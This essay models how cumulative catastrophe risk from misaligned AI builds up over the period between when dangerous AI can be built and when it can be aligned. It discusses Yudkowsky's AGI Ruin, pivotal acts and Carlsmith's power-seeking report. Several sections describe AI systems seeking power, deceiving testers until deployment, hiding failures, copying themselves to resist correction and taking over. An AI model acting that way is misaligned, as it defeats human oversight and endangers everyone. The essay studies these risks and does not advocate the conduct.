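# The Time Between Buildable and Alignable AI, and the Risk That Builds Up in It

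## Why the length of the window decides the cumulative risk

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. A misaligned AI pursues other goals. Many researchers worry most about a capable system that seeks power nobody meant it to have and gains so much that people permanently lose control. Catastrophe here means that loss of control or human extinction. Its likelihood depends on how hard alignment proves to be and how often people launch dangerous systems before they know how to make them safe.

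Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that people may decline to use a technology they cannot make safe. A catastrophe requires someone to deploy a misaligned system anyway, though one deployer may be enough. AI Safety Fundamentals, a course programme on AI risk, draws on several researchers' writings to explain how this could happen. A developer may wrongly conclude that its system is safe, or it may cut corners because it expects the first company to take most of the gains and because it bears only a small part of the danger its haste creates. Any one such decision may be unlikely to end in disaster. But developers may learn to build powerful AI well before they learn to build it safely, and the ability may spread fast, so developers could face many of these decisions in the meantime. Even if most of them are careful, one may still get it wrong. A late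 solution to alignment could therefore lead to catastrophe even if the problem is not extraordinarily hard.

The window opens when somebody can build dangerous AI. It closes when everyone who builds such AI can build it safely, or when such AI can no longer do catastrophic harm. Each decision during the window to build, run or deploy a dangerous system is a draw. The term recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn that holds a few destructive ones.

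### From one draw to many

Suppose every draw leads to catastrophe with the same probability p, the per-draw risk, and suppose the draws are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. Then all of N draws pass safely with probability (1 − p)^N. The cumulative risk, meaning the probability of at least one catastrophe, is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With a per-draw risk of 1%, ten draws give a cumulative risk of about 10%, 69 draws give 50% and 300 draws give 95%. If the per-draw risk falls to 0.1%, it takes about ten times as many draws to reach the same cumulative risk, so 693 draws give 50%.

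Real decisions about AI do not arrive as a numbered series of equal gambles. The number of actors changes over time, and so do the frequency of their draws and the danger in each. Write n(t) for the number of actors able to build dangerous AI at time t, r(t) for the draws each of them makes per year, and p(t) for the per-draw risk. The product of the three is the hazard rate, the rate at which catastrophe arrives at that moment if it has not arrived already. Adding up the hazard over a window of T years gives H, the number of catastrophes one would expect if the first did not put a stop to the rest:

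H = ∫₀ᵀ n(t) · r(t) · p(t) dt, and P = 1 − e^(−H)

The exponential comes from the same reasoning as before. If we divide the window into very short intervals and multiply together the chances of getting through each, the product approaches e^(−H). *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this expression for the survival of civilisation as a whole, with H as the area under a curve of the hazard over time. In a small AI example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 1% a month for a year makes H equal to 0.12, which gives a cumulative risk of about 11%.

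The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026 by a forecasting group, includes an example with several companies. The example covers the take-off, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The group measures this from the point where AI fully automates coding to the point where it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For illustration, the group supposes that the take-off lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation might lower that to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. In the formula, three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 1% risk in each gives a total risk of 42%. If the regulator allowed the same monthly risk for 30 months instead, the total would be about 60%.

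The 75% figure is contested. Gan compares it with the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of 25% for misaligned takeover by 2100, and with surveys of AI researchers that have medians of 5 to 10%.

### A window of uncertain length

Nobody knows when the window will end. A simple way to allow for this is to let the closing event, whatever it turns out to be, arrive at random as well. Say that catastrophe arrives at a constant rate λ per year and that some other closing event arrives at a constant rate μ. The cumulative risk is then the probability that catastrophe comes first. At time t the window is still open with probability e^(−(λ+μ)t); multiplying by λ and adding up over all future time gives

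P = λ/(λ + μ)

Here 1/μ is the average length the window would have if no catastrophe cut it short. With a hazard of 5% a year, the cumulative risk is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, for an average window of 2 years, and 50% for an average window of 20 years. The risk depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so in the 20-year case, a safety programme that halved the yearly hazard would reduce the risk to 33%, and so would a policy that halved only the average window.

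(A window of exactly 20 years would give 63%. The random version comes out lower because it includes a good chance of an early close.)

A constant hazard is a strong assumption, and probably a pessimistic one if safety researchers keep learning. If the hazard instead starts at 5% a year and declines continuously at a rate of 10% a year, H can never exceed 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, and the cumulative risk levels off at 39% even if the window never closes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general condition: long-run survival is possible only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough. If the hazard stayed at today's level, however low, the probability of survival would fall towards zero over time.

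### More actors every year

Growth in the number of actors works against that decline. If one actor can build dangerous AI at the start and the number doubles every year, the total over T years is (2^T − 1)/ln 2 actor-years. The table compares this with the case where the number stays at one, and gives the cumulative risk at a hazard of 1% per actor-year.

| Length of window | Actor-years, one actor | Cumulative risk | Actor-years, doubling yearly | Cumulative risk |
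|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2% | 4 | 4% |
| 5 years | 5 | 5% | 45 | 36% |
| 10 years | 10 | 10% | 1,476 | over 99.9% |

Growth in the number of actors hardly matters in a two-year window, but a ten-year window has 33 times the exposure of a five-year one. About half of all the actor-years fall in the window's final year, however long it lasts, so a forecast that is off by one year about the closing date is off by about a factor of two about the exposure. If nothing closes the window, the total risk stays bounded only if safety research cuts the per-draw risk by more than half every year, assuming that each actor draws as often as before.

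Doubling also makes the average window length a misleading guide to risk. If the window closes at a random time, the expected number of actor-years becomes infinite once the average window is longer than about 17 months, because a few very long and very crowded windows outweigh all the short ones. The probability of catastrophe stays below one, but an average window of two years does not mean that exposure is small.

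Yearly doubling is an illustration, not a measurement. AI Safety Fundamentals uses GPT-3 as an example of how fast large models have spread. OpenAI announced this language model in 2020 with an unprecedented number of parameters. Researchers at Huawei released a model of comparable size about a year later, and within roughly another half-year about six developers had done so, including in South Korea and Israel. But according to the same page, some researchers considered the Chinese models much worse than GPT-3, so a count of large models overstates the number of equally capable ones. None of these systems was dangerous in the relevant sense.

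Adding more actors can also change how each one behaves. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. Each laboratory keeps the benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. When every laboratory brings a fixed hazard of its own, newcomers can lead existing laboratories to put less computing power into research. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calibrates, because the newcomers add more risk than the existing laboratories remove.

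### When the window opens

The window could reasonably be said to open either when one actor can build dangerous AI or when several can afford to. The earlier date is the right one for adding up risk, because a single attempt can be fatal. But a lone developer can test for another six months without being overtaken, and attempts start to multiply only when others can afford to build dangerous AI too.

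The gap between the two dates can be large. Suppose the first dangerous system costs $10 billion, the price halves every year, and a dozen organisations could each spend $1 billion. All twelve could afford a system a little over three years after the first one became possible. Two people could agree on every fact about that world and still report windows that differ by that much, because one started counting at the first system and the other when all twelve could afford one.

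### What ends it

A closing event reduces one of the three quantities in the integral to zero or nearly zero: the number of actors, the rate at which they draw, or the risk in each draw.

Solving alignment lowers the per-draw risk only for those who use the solution. If one company finds out how to build aligned systems, its own draws become safe, but its competitors' draws stay risky unless they learn the method, can afford it, and choose to use it. Researchers call the extra burden of making a system safe the safety tax, or alignment tax. It may be more computing power, months of extra testing, or a product that does less. Suppose the aligned version of a system costs 30% more to run than a version that looks equally good in tests. A careful company pays the difference, a company short of money may not, and a company that believes its cheaper system is fine has no reason to. The window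 stays open until every company that could do catastrophic damage uses the solution, which may be years after alignment is solved.

How long the gap lasts depends on how the safety tax changes over time. *AI safety tax dynamics* suggests that the tax is probably not large once the technology is mature, because developers will by then have had a lot of practice at aligning very capable systems. Risk would then peak earlier, during mild to moderate superintelligence. AI Safety Fundamentals also expects the danger to drop soon after safe AI becomes affordable, because people will be less tempted to deploy unsafe AI and safe AI will help society withstand accidents. Both expectations are plausible, but neither source gives a date.

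The window could also end if better security, monitoring and protective AI kept misaligned systems from doing catastrophic harm, even as people went on launching them, perhaps in large numbers. This is the only ending in which such launches can continue indefinitely, and it lasts only while the defences keep pace with the strongest system that anyone runs against them.

One actor might gain the power to stop the rest. Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority large enough to let one actor dominate the world. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" for an action that prevents everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. Either would cut the number of actors to one, but the risk from that actor's own draws would remain, including the draw that produced the advantage.

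Governments or companies might agree to a halt, which would stop the risk from accumulating while it lasted. If the halt has an end date, the window reopens afterwards unless researchers have solved alignment by then. The world may also be more dangerous after a halt than before it. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement broke down, the chips it had kept from being used for research could feed a very fast take-off.

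The remaining way the window can close is the catastrophe itself, after which no more risk accumulates. A short window is therefore good news only if it closed in one of the other ways.

Modellers often assume one of these endings. Gan counts hazard only up to the end of the take-off, reasoning that a superhuman AI that people still control at that point could help align its successors. This assumption is reasonable for the company that owns the AI, but with three companies in the race, it also requires the first to finish to share its methods with the others or find a way to restrain them.

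### Draws that succeed or fail together

The formula for N draws assumes that the draws are independent, but AI systems are not very independent of one another. Developers train them by similar methods on similar data, and many products run on the same underlying model. Carlsmith notes that the safety of different actors' systems can be correlated even without coordination, for instance because alignment turns out to be easy or hard for everybody.

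If 100 draws each carry a 1% risk and are independent, the cumulative risk is 63%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them go wrong or none does, the cumulative risk is 1%, the same as for a single draw. Reality presumably lies somewhere between. For example, there might be a 10% chance that the standard training method has a hidden flaw that gives every draw a 10% risk, and a 90% chance that it has no flaw and carries no risk. The average per-draw risk would still be 1%, but the cumulative risk would be about 10% after 100 draws and would never exceed 10%, however many draws followed.

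Correlation also changes what people can learn from having survived. If the draws are independent and the per-draw risk is known, people learn nothing about the fifty-first launch from fifty safe ones. In the example with the hidden flaw, fifty safe launches lower the probability of the flaw from 10% to less than 0.1%. This is perhaps the best argument against multiplying small risks over many actors and years, because a real danger common to all systems would show early. But the fifty-first system may be far more capable than the fifty before it, and a flaw that is harmless in a weak system could be fatal in a strong one. How reassuring a safe record is depends on how similar the draws are, which is hard to know in advance.

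Draws can also affect each other because people respond to what they observe. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that a system is safe, considers a company that withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it observes one competently attempting to cause a catastrophe, and redeploys them only after a fresh review. The risk is then roughly the probability that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the company catches it with probability c, the risk over an unlimited series of attempts is s/(s + c), which has the same form as λ/(λ + μ). If detection is nine times as likely as success, the risk never exceeds 10%, however many attempts there are. But this works within one company because it sees its own failures and controls its own systems. A hundred developers who do not report to each other would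 benefit much less from any one failed attempt.

### Exposure over time and the price of a launch

Only some risks grow with time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called these state risks and distinguished them from step risks, which later writers often call transition risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk, because the chance of a strike accumulates for as long as humanity stays vulnerable. A transition risk is concentrated around one event. The paper classes the creation of the first superintelligence as a transition risk, because afterwards either the catastrophe has happened or the new system can prevent further catastrophes.

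Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery. Each day without the operation carries a small risk of death, and these risks add up. The operation carries one large risk, but if it succeeds, the patient has many good years ahead. AI is the operation, and the daily risk comes from disease, ageing and the world's other dangers. On this view, the risk from AI depends on how safe the launch is, and we can infer little about it from the length of the wait.

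The comparison is sound for one patient and one operation. Bostrom adds in a note that there may be no single moment of launch, only a spread-out process of advances and deployments, though he expects his reasoning to carry over. But a spread-out process makes a considerable difference to the cumulative risk. If fifty developers each launch a system once, and each launch carries a transition risk of 1%, the world faces a 39% chance that at least one goes wrong. The world is exposed to all fifty launches, so a transition risk for each developer adds up like a state risk for everyone else, unless the first launch succeeds and makes the other forty-nine unnecessary or impossible.

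Both kinds can be present in a single system. Gan assigns AI a state hazard, which accrues each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and a step hazard, which accrues with each gain in capability. Without safety research, slower development adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, so the total hazard increases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar conclusion for technology in general, and extend it to hazards that depend on the speed of development raised to some power. If the power is one, the danger per month and the number of months offset each other, and the total hazard is the same at any speed. Faster development is safer if the power is below one and more dangerous if it is above one. They limit these results to cases where protective measures speed up along with dangerous technology. If only the dangerous technology speeds up, the total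 hazard can rise without limit.

Safety research can make a longer window less risky. In Gan's scenario, a month of it at the usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. In the racing model based on the same scenario, three racing laboratories finish the take-off in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common limit on research would stretch the take-off to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, not estimates, but they show how a longer window can be safer. Cumulative risk is determined by the integral of the hazard over the whole window, so extra months lower it if people use them to make later draws safer by more than the added exposure raises the risk. Extra months increase it when new actors arrive and the risk per draw stays the same.

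### Short, or long and crowded

Expectations about the window fall into two broad camps. The first expects a short window, ended by the take-off. AI systems that do AI research speed up their own improvement, and the leading project moves far ahead within months or a few years. A handful of draws then decides the outcome, perhaps because the first mover gains a large enough lead to end the competition. In such a forecast, the cumulative risk depends almost entirely on the risk per draw, which may be very high, and hardly at all on the number of actors. In Gan's version of the 18-month take-off, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, and a month at the final hazard level would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe.

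On the other view, the window is long and more organisations enter it each year. The cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling, so an ability that only the richest laboratory had at first comes within reach of dozens of organisations and later hundreds, none of which can stop the others. The risk per draw can be quite low and the cumulative risk still high, because there are so many draws. Most of the risk falls near the end of the window, when draws are most frequent.

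The disagreement is largely about whether the take-off is shorter than the lag before followers arrive. If it is, few others ever get to draw. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and its example take-off lasts 18 months. On those figures, a rival starts its own take-off when the leader still has ten months or more to go, so even a window that short would contain draws by more than one country.

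## Yudkowsky's 2022 estimate: five more actors within two years

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) is a list of 43 points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, is likely to kill everyone. In point 4, he estimates that five other actors will be able to destroy the world with AGI within two years after the first actor can. He gives the estimate in half a sentence, as part of an argument that runs from point 3 to point 7.

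### A first try and a time limit

Yudkowsky starts by claiming that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He calls a system dangerous if a misaligned version of it would kill everyone. For instance, it might be able to design self-replicating nanotechnology and pay somebody online to combine the ingredients, or to break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but they can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He thinks people would work out how to align AI within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

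Point 4 adds a time limit. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. So weaker and weaker actors, with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to build AGI. If all the powerful actors refrained together, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

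A cautious developer might decide to build only a system too weak to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky answers that such a system is safe in the way a sponge is safe, and that it would not stop a laboratory whose leaders scorn talk of AGI safety from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of such a laboratory is Facebook AI Research.

Yudkowsky concludes that somebody has to carry out a pivotal act while only one or a few actors have AGI. His example is burning all the world's GPUs with nanomachines. He does not advocate this, and chose it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take. His point 7 is that no weak AI could carry out such an act. If people's existing abilities were enough to stop everyone else from building AGI, they could do so now without AI. Since those abilities are not enough, people would need a system that can do things they could not work out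 for themselves, and such a system would be too capable for weakness alone to make it safe.

### From five followers to a deadline

Yudkowsky's estimate implies six actors after two years. If each makes one draw, the cumulative risk is 26% at a per-draw risk of 5%, and 74% at a per-draw risk of 20%. Going from one actor to six in two years means doubling about every nine months, and at that rate there would be 36 actors after four years. With a hazard of 5% per actor-year, the cumulative risk would be about 24% after two years and 86% after four. Yudkowsky does not extend his estimate that far, but he expects increasingly weak actors to keep arriving.

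Yudkowsky's own estimate of the per-draw risk is much higher than 20%. He thinks a powerful AGI built with present techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. He would gladly accept one that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He also thinks that a developer who got the risk clearly below certainty could get it below 5% with only slightly more effort. On that view, any developer who got the per-draw risk down to 20% would soon reduce it further.

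If each draw has a 95% chance of being fatal, the first brings the cumulative risk to 95%, and all later draws together can add at most five percentage points. The number of actors still matters, because every one of them has to decide not to build. Suppose that any draw is certain to be fatal and that each actor independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The risk is then 10% with one actor, 47% with six and 98% with 36. In practice it may be higher, since a developer who expects its competitors to go ahead has less reason to hold back. For Yudkowsky, the window is therefore the time a careful leader has before the first reckless follower catches up.

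If Yudkowsky is wrong about alignment, he is probably wrong about all six actors, so their outcomes are highly correlated. Extra actors then make it more likely that someone builds a powerful AI at all, but each one built after the first adds little further risk.

### The acute risk period

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded, had set out the reasoning behind pivotal acts five years earlier. In a strategy statement published with its fundraiser, MIRI (2017) used the term "acute risk period" for the time when AGI threatens to cause an existential catastrophe. This period is nearly the same as the window, but MIRI expected it to last until somebody used a solution to alignment to end it, not just until researchers found one.

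MIRI worked backwards from a good outcome, reasoning that humanity first needs a stable period to work out what long-run future it wants, because irreversible decisions made in a hurry are likely to be catastrophic. To get there, someone has to end the acute risk period with a powerful technology, and MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do this. It therefore hoped that a careful project would build an aligned AGI with the minimum abilities needed and use it to automate a small set of scientific and engineering tasks, which together would amount to what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. MIRI thought this was the most likely route to success, though not the only one.

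The careful project would also need a large enough lead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. MIRI did not say how much time, but it expected that aligning most kinds of AGI after the fact would take "long, multi-year delays". If Yudkowsky's later estimate is right, a developer that built AGI first and then needed three years to align it would have five competitors with AGI a year before it finished. To avoid such delays, MIRI wanted leading researchers to choose designs early on that would be easy to understand and align. In 2017 it did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions.

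### Soares on how many things must go right

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within present lifetimes is above 90%. He was responding to people who said he seemed to think catastrophe required an unlikely series of events. He replied that survival does, because any one of many failures is enough to cause ruin, which is what he means by "disjunctive". Survival has three main requirements, each with further conditions. The state of the world has to leave room for a good deployment of AGI, researchers have to solve the technical problem in time, and the organisation that reaches AGI first has to recognise a real solution and use it well.

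One of the conditions is that a leading organisation has time to build AGI, align it and use it. Soares thinks this very likely requires either that only one organisation can build AGI for several years, or that every organisation able to build it is very cautious and avoids pressuring the others. Yudkowsky's estimate all but rules out a monopoly of several years, so all six organisations would need to be very cautious. Soares also thinks the length of the lead depends partly on secrecy. A team that keeps its insights to itself might have three years to work out alignment after reaching AGI, or six months if it leaks them.

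One objection is that the probabilities of these conditions can't simply be multiplied. If ten things must go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of success is 11% if they are independent, but 80% if they all succeed or fail together. Soares agrees that his conditions are correlated, mostly through humanity's general competence, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product. He says that listing more problems could not push it below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. But he is not hopeful, and gives the American government's handling of COVID-19 as an example of what to expect.

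In the comments on the post, titotal objected that Soares had left out an important premise, that an early rogue AI would be practically certain to defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who edited the post, replied that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution and that machines could go far beyond it. He cited AlphaGo Zero as a strong hint of this, but not a proof. The program surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself.

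However, Bensinger defended the claim that at least one early system would be capable enough, and he counted any AGI built within five years of the first as early. At Yudkowsky's rate of growth, the number of actors would reach nearly 90 by then. It is much easier to believe that at least one of 90 actors would build a system able to defeat humanity than that the first would. And if some earlier systems tried and failed, people would have a chance to learn from dangerous systems, contrary to point 3.

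### How good the estimate is

Yudkowsky gives no data or calculation for his figure. Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, he puts the time before someone else destroys the world at six months, one year, two years and three years. At one point he describes half a dozen other builders being ready within six months, which would mean the number of actors doubled about every two months instead of every nine. He uses these intervals to illustrate his argument and probably did not intend them as forecasts, but they suggest that "five in two years" means something like "a handful within a few years".

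Nobody has yet shown that they can build an AI able to destroy the world, so the estimate cannot be checked directly. The nearest evidence is how long competitors take to match less dangerous systems. The spread of models the size of GPT-3 fits the estimate quite well, but size is easier to match than ability.

The estimate assumes that the algorithms are public and that GPUs are everywhere. Both conditions are partly a matter of choice. A leading laboratory can stop publishing, and Soares's contrast between three years and six months assumes that secrecy would make a large difference. Widespread GPUs help an actor only if it has enough of them. If the first dangerous system takes 100,000 chips in a single data centre, a university with 500 could catch up only once better algorithms or cheaper hardware had cut the requirement by a factor of 200. That would take between seven and eight years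 if the requirement halved every year, and about two if it halved every three months. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls, and Yudkowsky does not say how fast he expects it to fall.

### The dispute over pivotal acts

In August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their views of Yudkowsky's arguments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The need for a pivotal act was among the points they disagreed with most. They accepted that someone has to end the acute risk period, but not that a small number of actors would have to do it in one unilateral move. One member thought there were better uses for an AGI, such as explaining the risks of misalignment, designing better regulation or persuading people to adopt stronger restrictions. The same person thought that most of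 the world would be happy to do without an extremely ambitious AGI and that only a tiny group wants to build one.

Yudkowsky had anticipated something like this in point 7. Using AI to improve public debate would be "cool", he wrote, but would not stop Facebook AI Research six months later, or an open-source group a year later. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes that better arguments will be enough by themselves, but it is less convincing against regulation. He argues that people would already have acted if they could, which assumes that their willingness to act stays the same. Governments already have the means to shut down the largest data centres. They lack a reason that they all accept, and clear evidence of danger might provide one. Another DeepMind researcher wrote that the conversation would change dramatically if interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems,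 conclusively showed that an existing prototype was trying to kill people. Soares thinks it wishful to hope that a warning would make people take the danger seriously, given how governments responded to the pandemic.

The DeepMind researchers disagreed about whether cooperation could provide more time. One thought that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that cooperation between Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough to end the acute risk period. Whether it would be enough depends on who the six actors are. An agreement among Western laboratories could cover all six or only four, and if an AGI built by any of them would be fatal, covering four is not much better than covering none. The researchers' opinions are not evidence for or against Yudkowsky's figure, because some of them worked from a summary of point 4 that omitted it, and none of them discussed it in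 their comments on that point.

A pivotal act is also a draw. Yudkowsky compares an AGI that can carry one out to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its builders actively keep it under control. Whether the act is worth the risk depends on what would happen without it. If the leader abstains and five followers each draw once with a 20% risk, the cumulative risk is 67%. A pivotal act with a 50% chance of catastrophe would then be safer, provided that success stopped all five. If each follower's risk is 5%, the cumulative risk is only 23%, and the same act would be reckless. The leader would have to estimate both the act's risk and the followers' risk beforehand, with little time and no precedent. Its employees might also underestimate the danger of their own AI relative to others'.

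By 2025, MIRI was calling for a worldwide halt instead. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), written mainly by Bensinger and reviewed by Soares and Yudkowsky, repeats the reasoning of point 4, that incautious projects can go ahead even if a cautious one stops, but gives no number of actors and no time limit. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. It wants them to track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they can enforce a ban. This is close to a stop to progress everywhere, the one exception Yudkowsky had allowed in 2022. MIRI also thinks that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. If so, a leader working alone would run out of time whether the five other actors arrived after six months or after three years.

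## Carlsmith's 2021 report: more and more actors, with correction along the way

Yudkowsky expects no chance to correct the first serious mistake. Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers a slower route to catastrophe, in which more and more developers deploy systems that turn out to seek power. People catch and correct some of these systems, but the failures they don't correct add up. He gives a probability for each step and sets a deadline of 2070, but he doesn't estimate how long the window would last.

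### Six premises

The report covers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research or political strategy. They make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith assigns each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

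| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and collectively do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
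| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. He does not put much weight on the total, which ranges from about 1% to 40% when he gives the premises low and high probabilities. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but left the six original probabilities in the report. If he changed only the fourth and fifth, their combined probability must have risen from 26% to more than 50%.

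A trillion dollars is about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina. The fourth premise counts damage "collectively", so a thousand unrelated systems that each did a billion dollars of damage would satisfy it. Carlsmith thinks catastrophe itself could happen this way, without any single system or deployment causing it. The formula for N draws omits this possibility because it counts only draws that are each disastrous on their own.

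### Why anyone would deploy them

The fourth premise depends on people putting misaligned systems to use. Carlsmith defines deployment as the point where a system leaves the laboratory and gains influence over the real world, even if people only follow its advice. Deployment is often gradual. OpenAI first let a few people use GPT-3 and later offered limited access through a service it still controlled, so what looks like one launch may carry several chances of failure. A system could also break out during training or testing, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. Some AI agents did this in 2026.

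Carlsmith compares risky launches with carbon emissions because developers bear only part of the danger they create. Unlike a polluter, who hardly suffers from his own emissions, a developer could die in a catastrophe he caused. But his own launch may add very little to the danger he faces. If a hundred developers each plan a launch with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, together they create a risk of 9.5%. A developer who withdraws still faces a 9.4% risk and gives up all his profit.

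Competition makes this worse if being first is valuable. When one developer skips three months of safety tests, its rivals have to either fall behind or skip tests too, which puts the first developer under pressure to cut more. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but regulation, legal liability and market forces seem to have kept them from competing by cutting safety. Carlsmith thinks we can't tell from abstract models whether the same will happen with AI.

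Carlsmith expects that once somebody can build these systems, a growing number of others around the world will become able to, unless people actively prevent it. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't say how many or how fast. He worries because the newcomers will differ from one another. Some will be overconfident about their own systems, some will care more about profit or power than about the harm to others, and some will work where no regulator or court can reach them.

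Carlsmith mentions the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Likewise, if twenty developers each assess the same dangerous design, the one that launches it is probably the one that most underestimated the danger. The average assessment may be quite accurate, but each additional developer adds another chance that someone will misjudge the danger badly.

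Careless developers may also gain ground, because money they don't spend on alignment can go into making their systems more capable. The least responsible actors could then end up owning the most powerful systems. Carlsmith notes that responsible developers may attract more money and talent, which would work against this trend.

### What 65% means without a window

The fourth premise combines all these decisions into a single probability. If the decisions are independent, ten with a 10% chance each of causing serious damage give a total of 65%, and so do 105 with a 1% chance each. Carlsmith doesn't have to choose between these cases, because he only asks whether the damage happens by 2070. He says that a later date would raise his numbers, as expected for a risk that accumulates.

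The yearly rate implied by the 65% depends on T, the number of years between when developers can first build such systems and 2070. If the rate is constant, it equals −ln(1 − 0.65)/T, or 1.05/T. That is 3.5% a year if developers can first build the systems in 2040 (T = 30), and 21% a year if they can't until 2065 (T = 5).

This makes it risky to use the 65% in a forecast with a different window. The chance of trillion-dollar damage is 16% over five years at 3.5% a year, and 99.8% over 30 years at 21% a year. Someone who expects a five-year window and uses Carlsmith's 65% could be assuming six times as much danger per year as they intended.

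His 65% has to cover many possible starting dates. Suppose starts in 2040 and 2065 are equally likely. A rate of about 9% a year then gives 93% for the early start and 37% for the late one, for an average of 65%. The rate for permanent loss of power is lower because the fifth premise also has to hold. Both premises hold with a probability of 26%, which comes to 1% a year over 30 years or 6% a year over five.

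The constant rate is only a simplification, since Carlsmith expects both new actors and learning from failures.

### Useless systems, corrected systems and warnings

An obviously misaligned system is usually useless. If cleaning robots kept killing cats, few people would buy them. Carlsmith expects even very careless developers to test a system extensively before launching it. Failures are also expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Many misaligned systems will therefore probably never reach deployment.

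The risk comes from systems that are very useful and behave well in tests. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees far more intelligent than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or win elections for anyone who gives them enough food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that got them more of either. People would find it very hard not to use them during a pandemic, and those who refused would lose elections and fall behind business rivals.

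Tests can miss the danger because the world outside differs from the laboratory, or because the system is deceptive. A system with long-term goals and a good understanding of its situation has a reason to behave well until deployment gives it more influence. Parents can spot a child's lies, but they would find it harder to spot those of an adult much cleverer than they are. Testing may therefore reduce the number of dangerous systems deployed a lot more than it reduces the risk. If it stops 90 clumsy systems out of 100 and misses the ten that can hide their intentions, it may have stopped only the ones that people could have dealt with anyway.

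People can still correct a system after deployment. Correction may be easy, as when a laboratory notices that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith calls early failures in fairly weak systems "warning shots". He expects a good number of them before any system does a trillion dollars of damage, partly because weaker systems are worse at judging when they will get caught. After a bad enough failure, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or agree on bans. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

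These expectations are among his main reasons for not putting the fourth premise above 65%. But he doubts that warnings are enough, because people can notice a problem without knowing how to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Warning shots also become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people will notice, even if alignment hasn't improved. A year without incidents could mean that the methods work or that the systems hide their failures better, so a safe record is less reassuring than it would be for aircraft.

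Some developers may go ahead even when everyone knows about the danger. Climate change was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s. The safety tax also makes correction harder, because it puts careful people who use aligned systems for defence at a disadvantage against the systems they are trying to stop.

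### Five kinds of take-off

Much of the literature on AI catastrophe assumes a dramatic take-off, and Carlsmith separates five ideas that often go together:

- A *fast* take-off goes from one level of capability to a much higher and riskier one in a short time.
- A *discontinuous* take-off goes much faster than past trends would have led people to expect.
- A *concentrated* take-off leaves one actor or group, possibly the AI itself, with far more powerful AI than anyone else has.
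- In an *intelligence explosion*, AI speeds up the development of AI, and capabilities grow explosively for at least some period.
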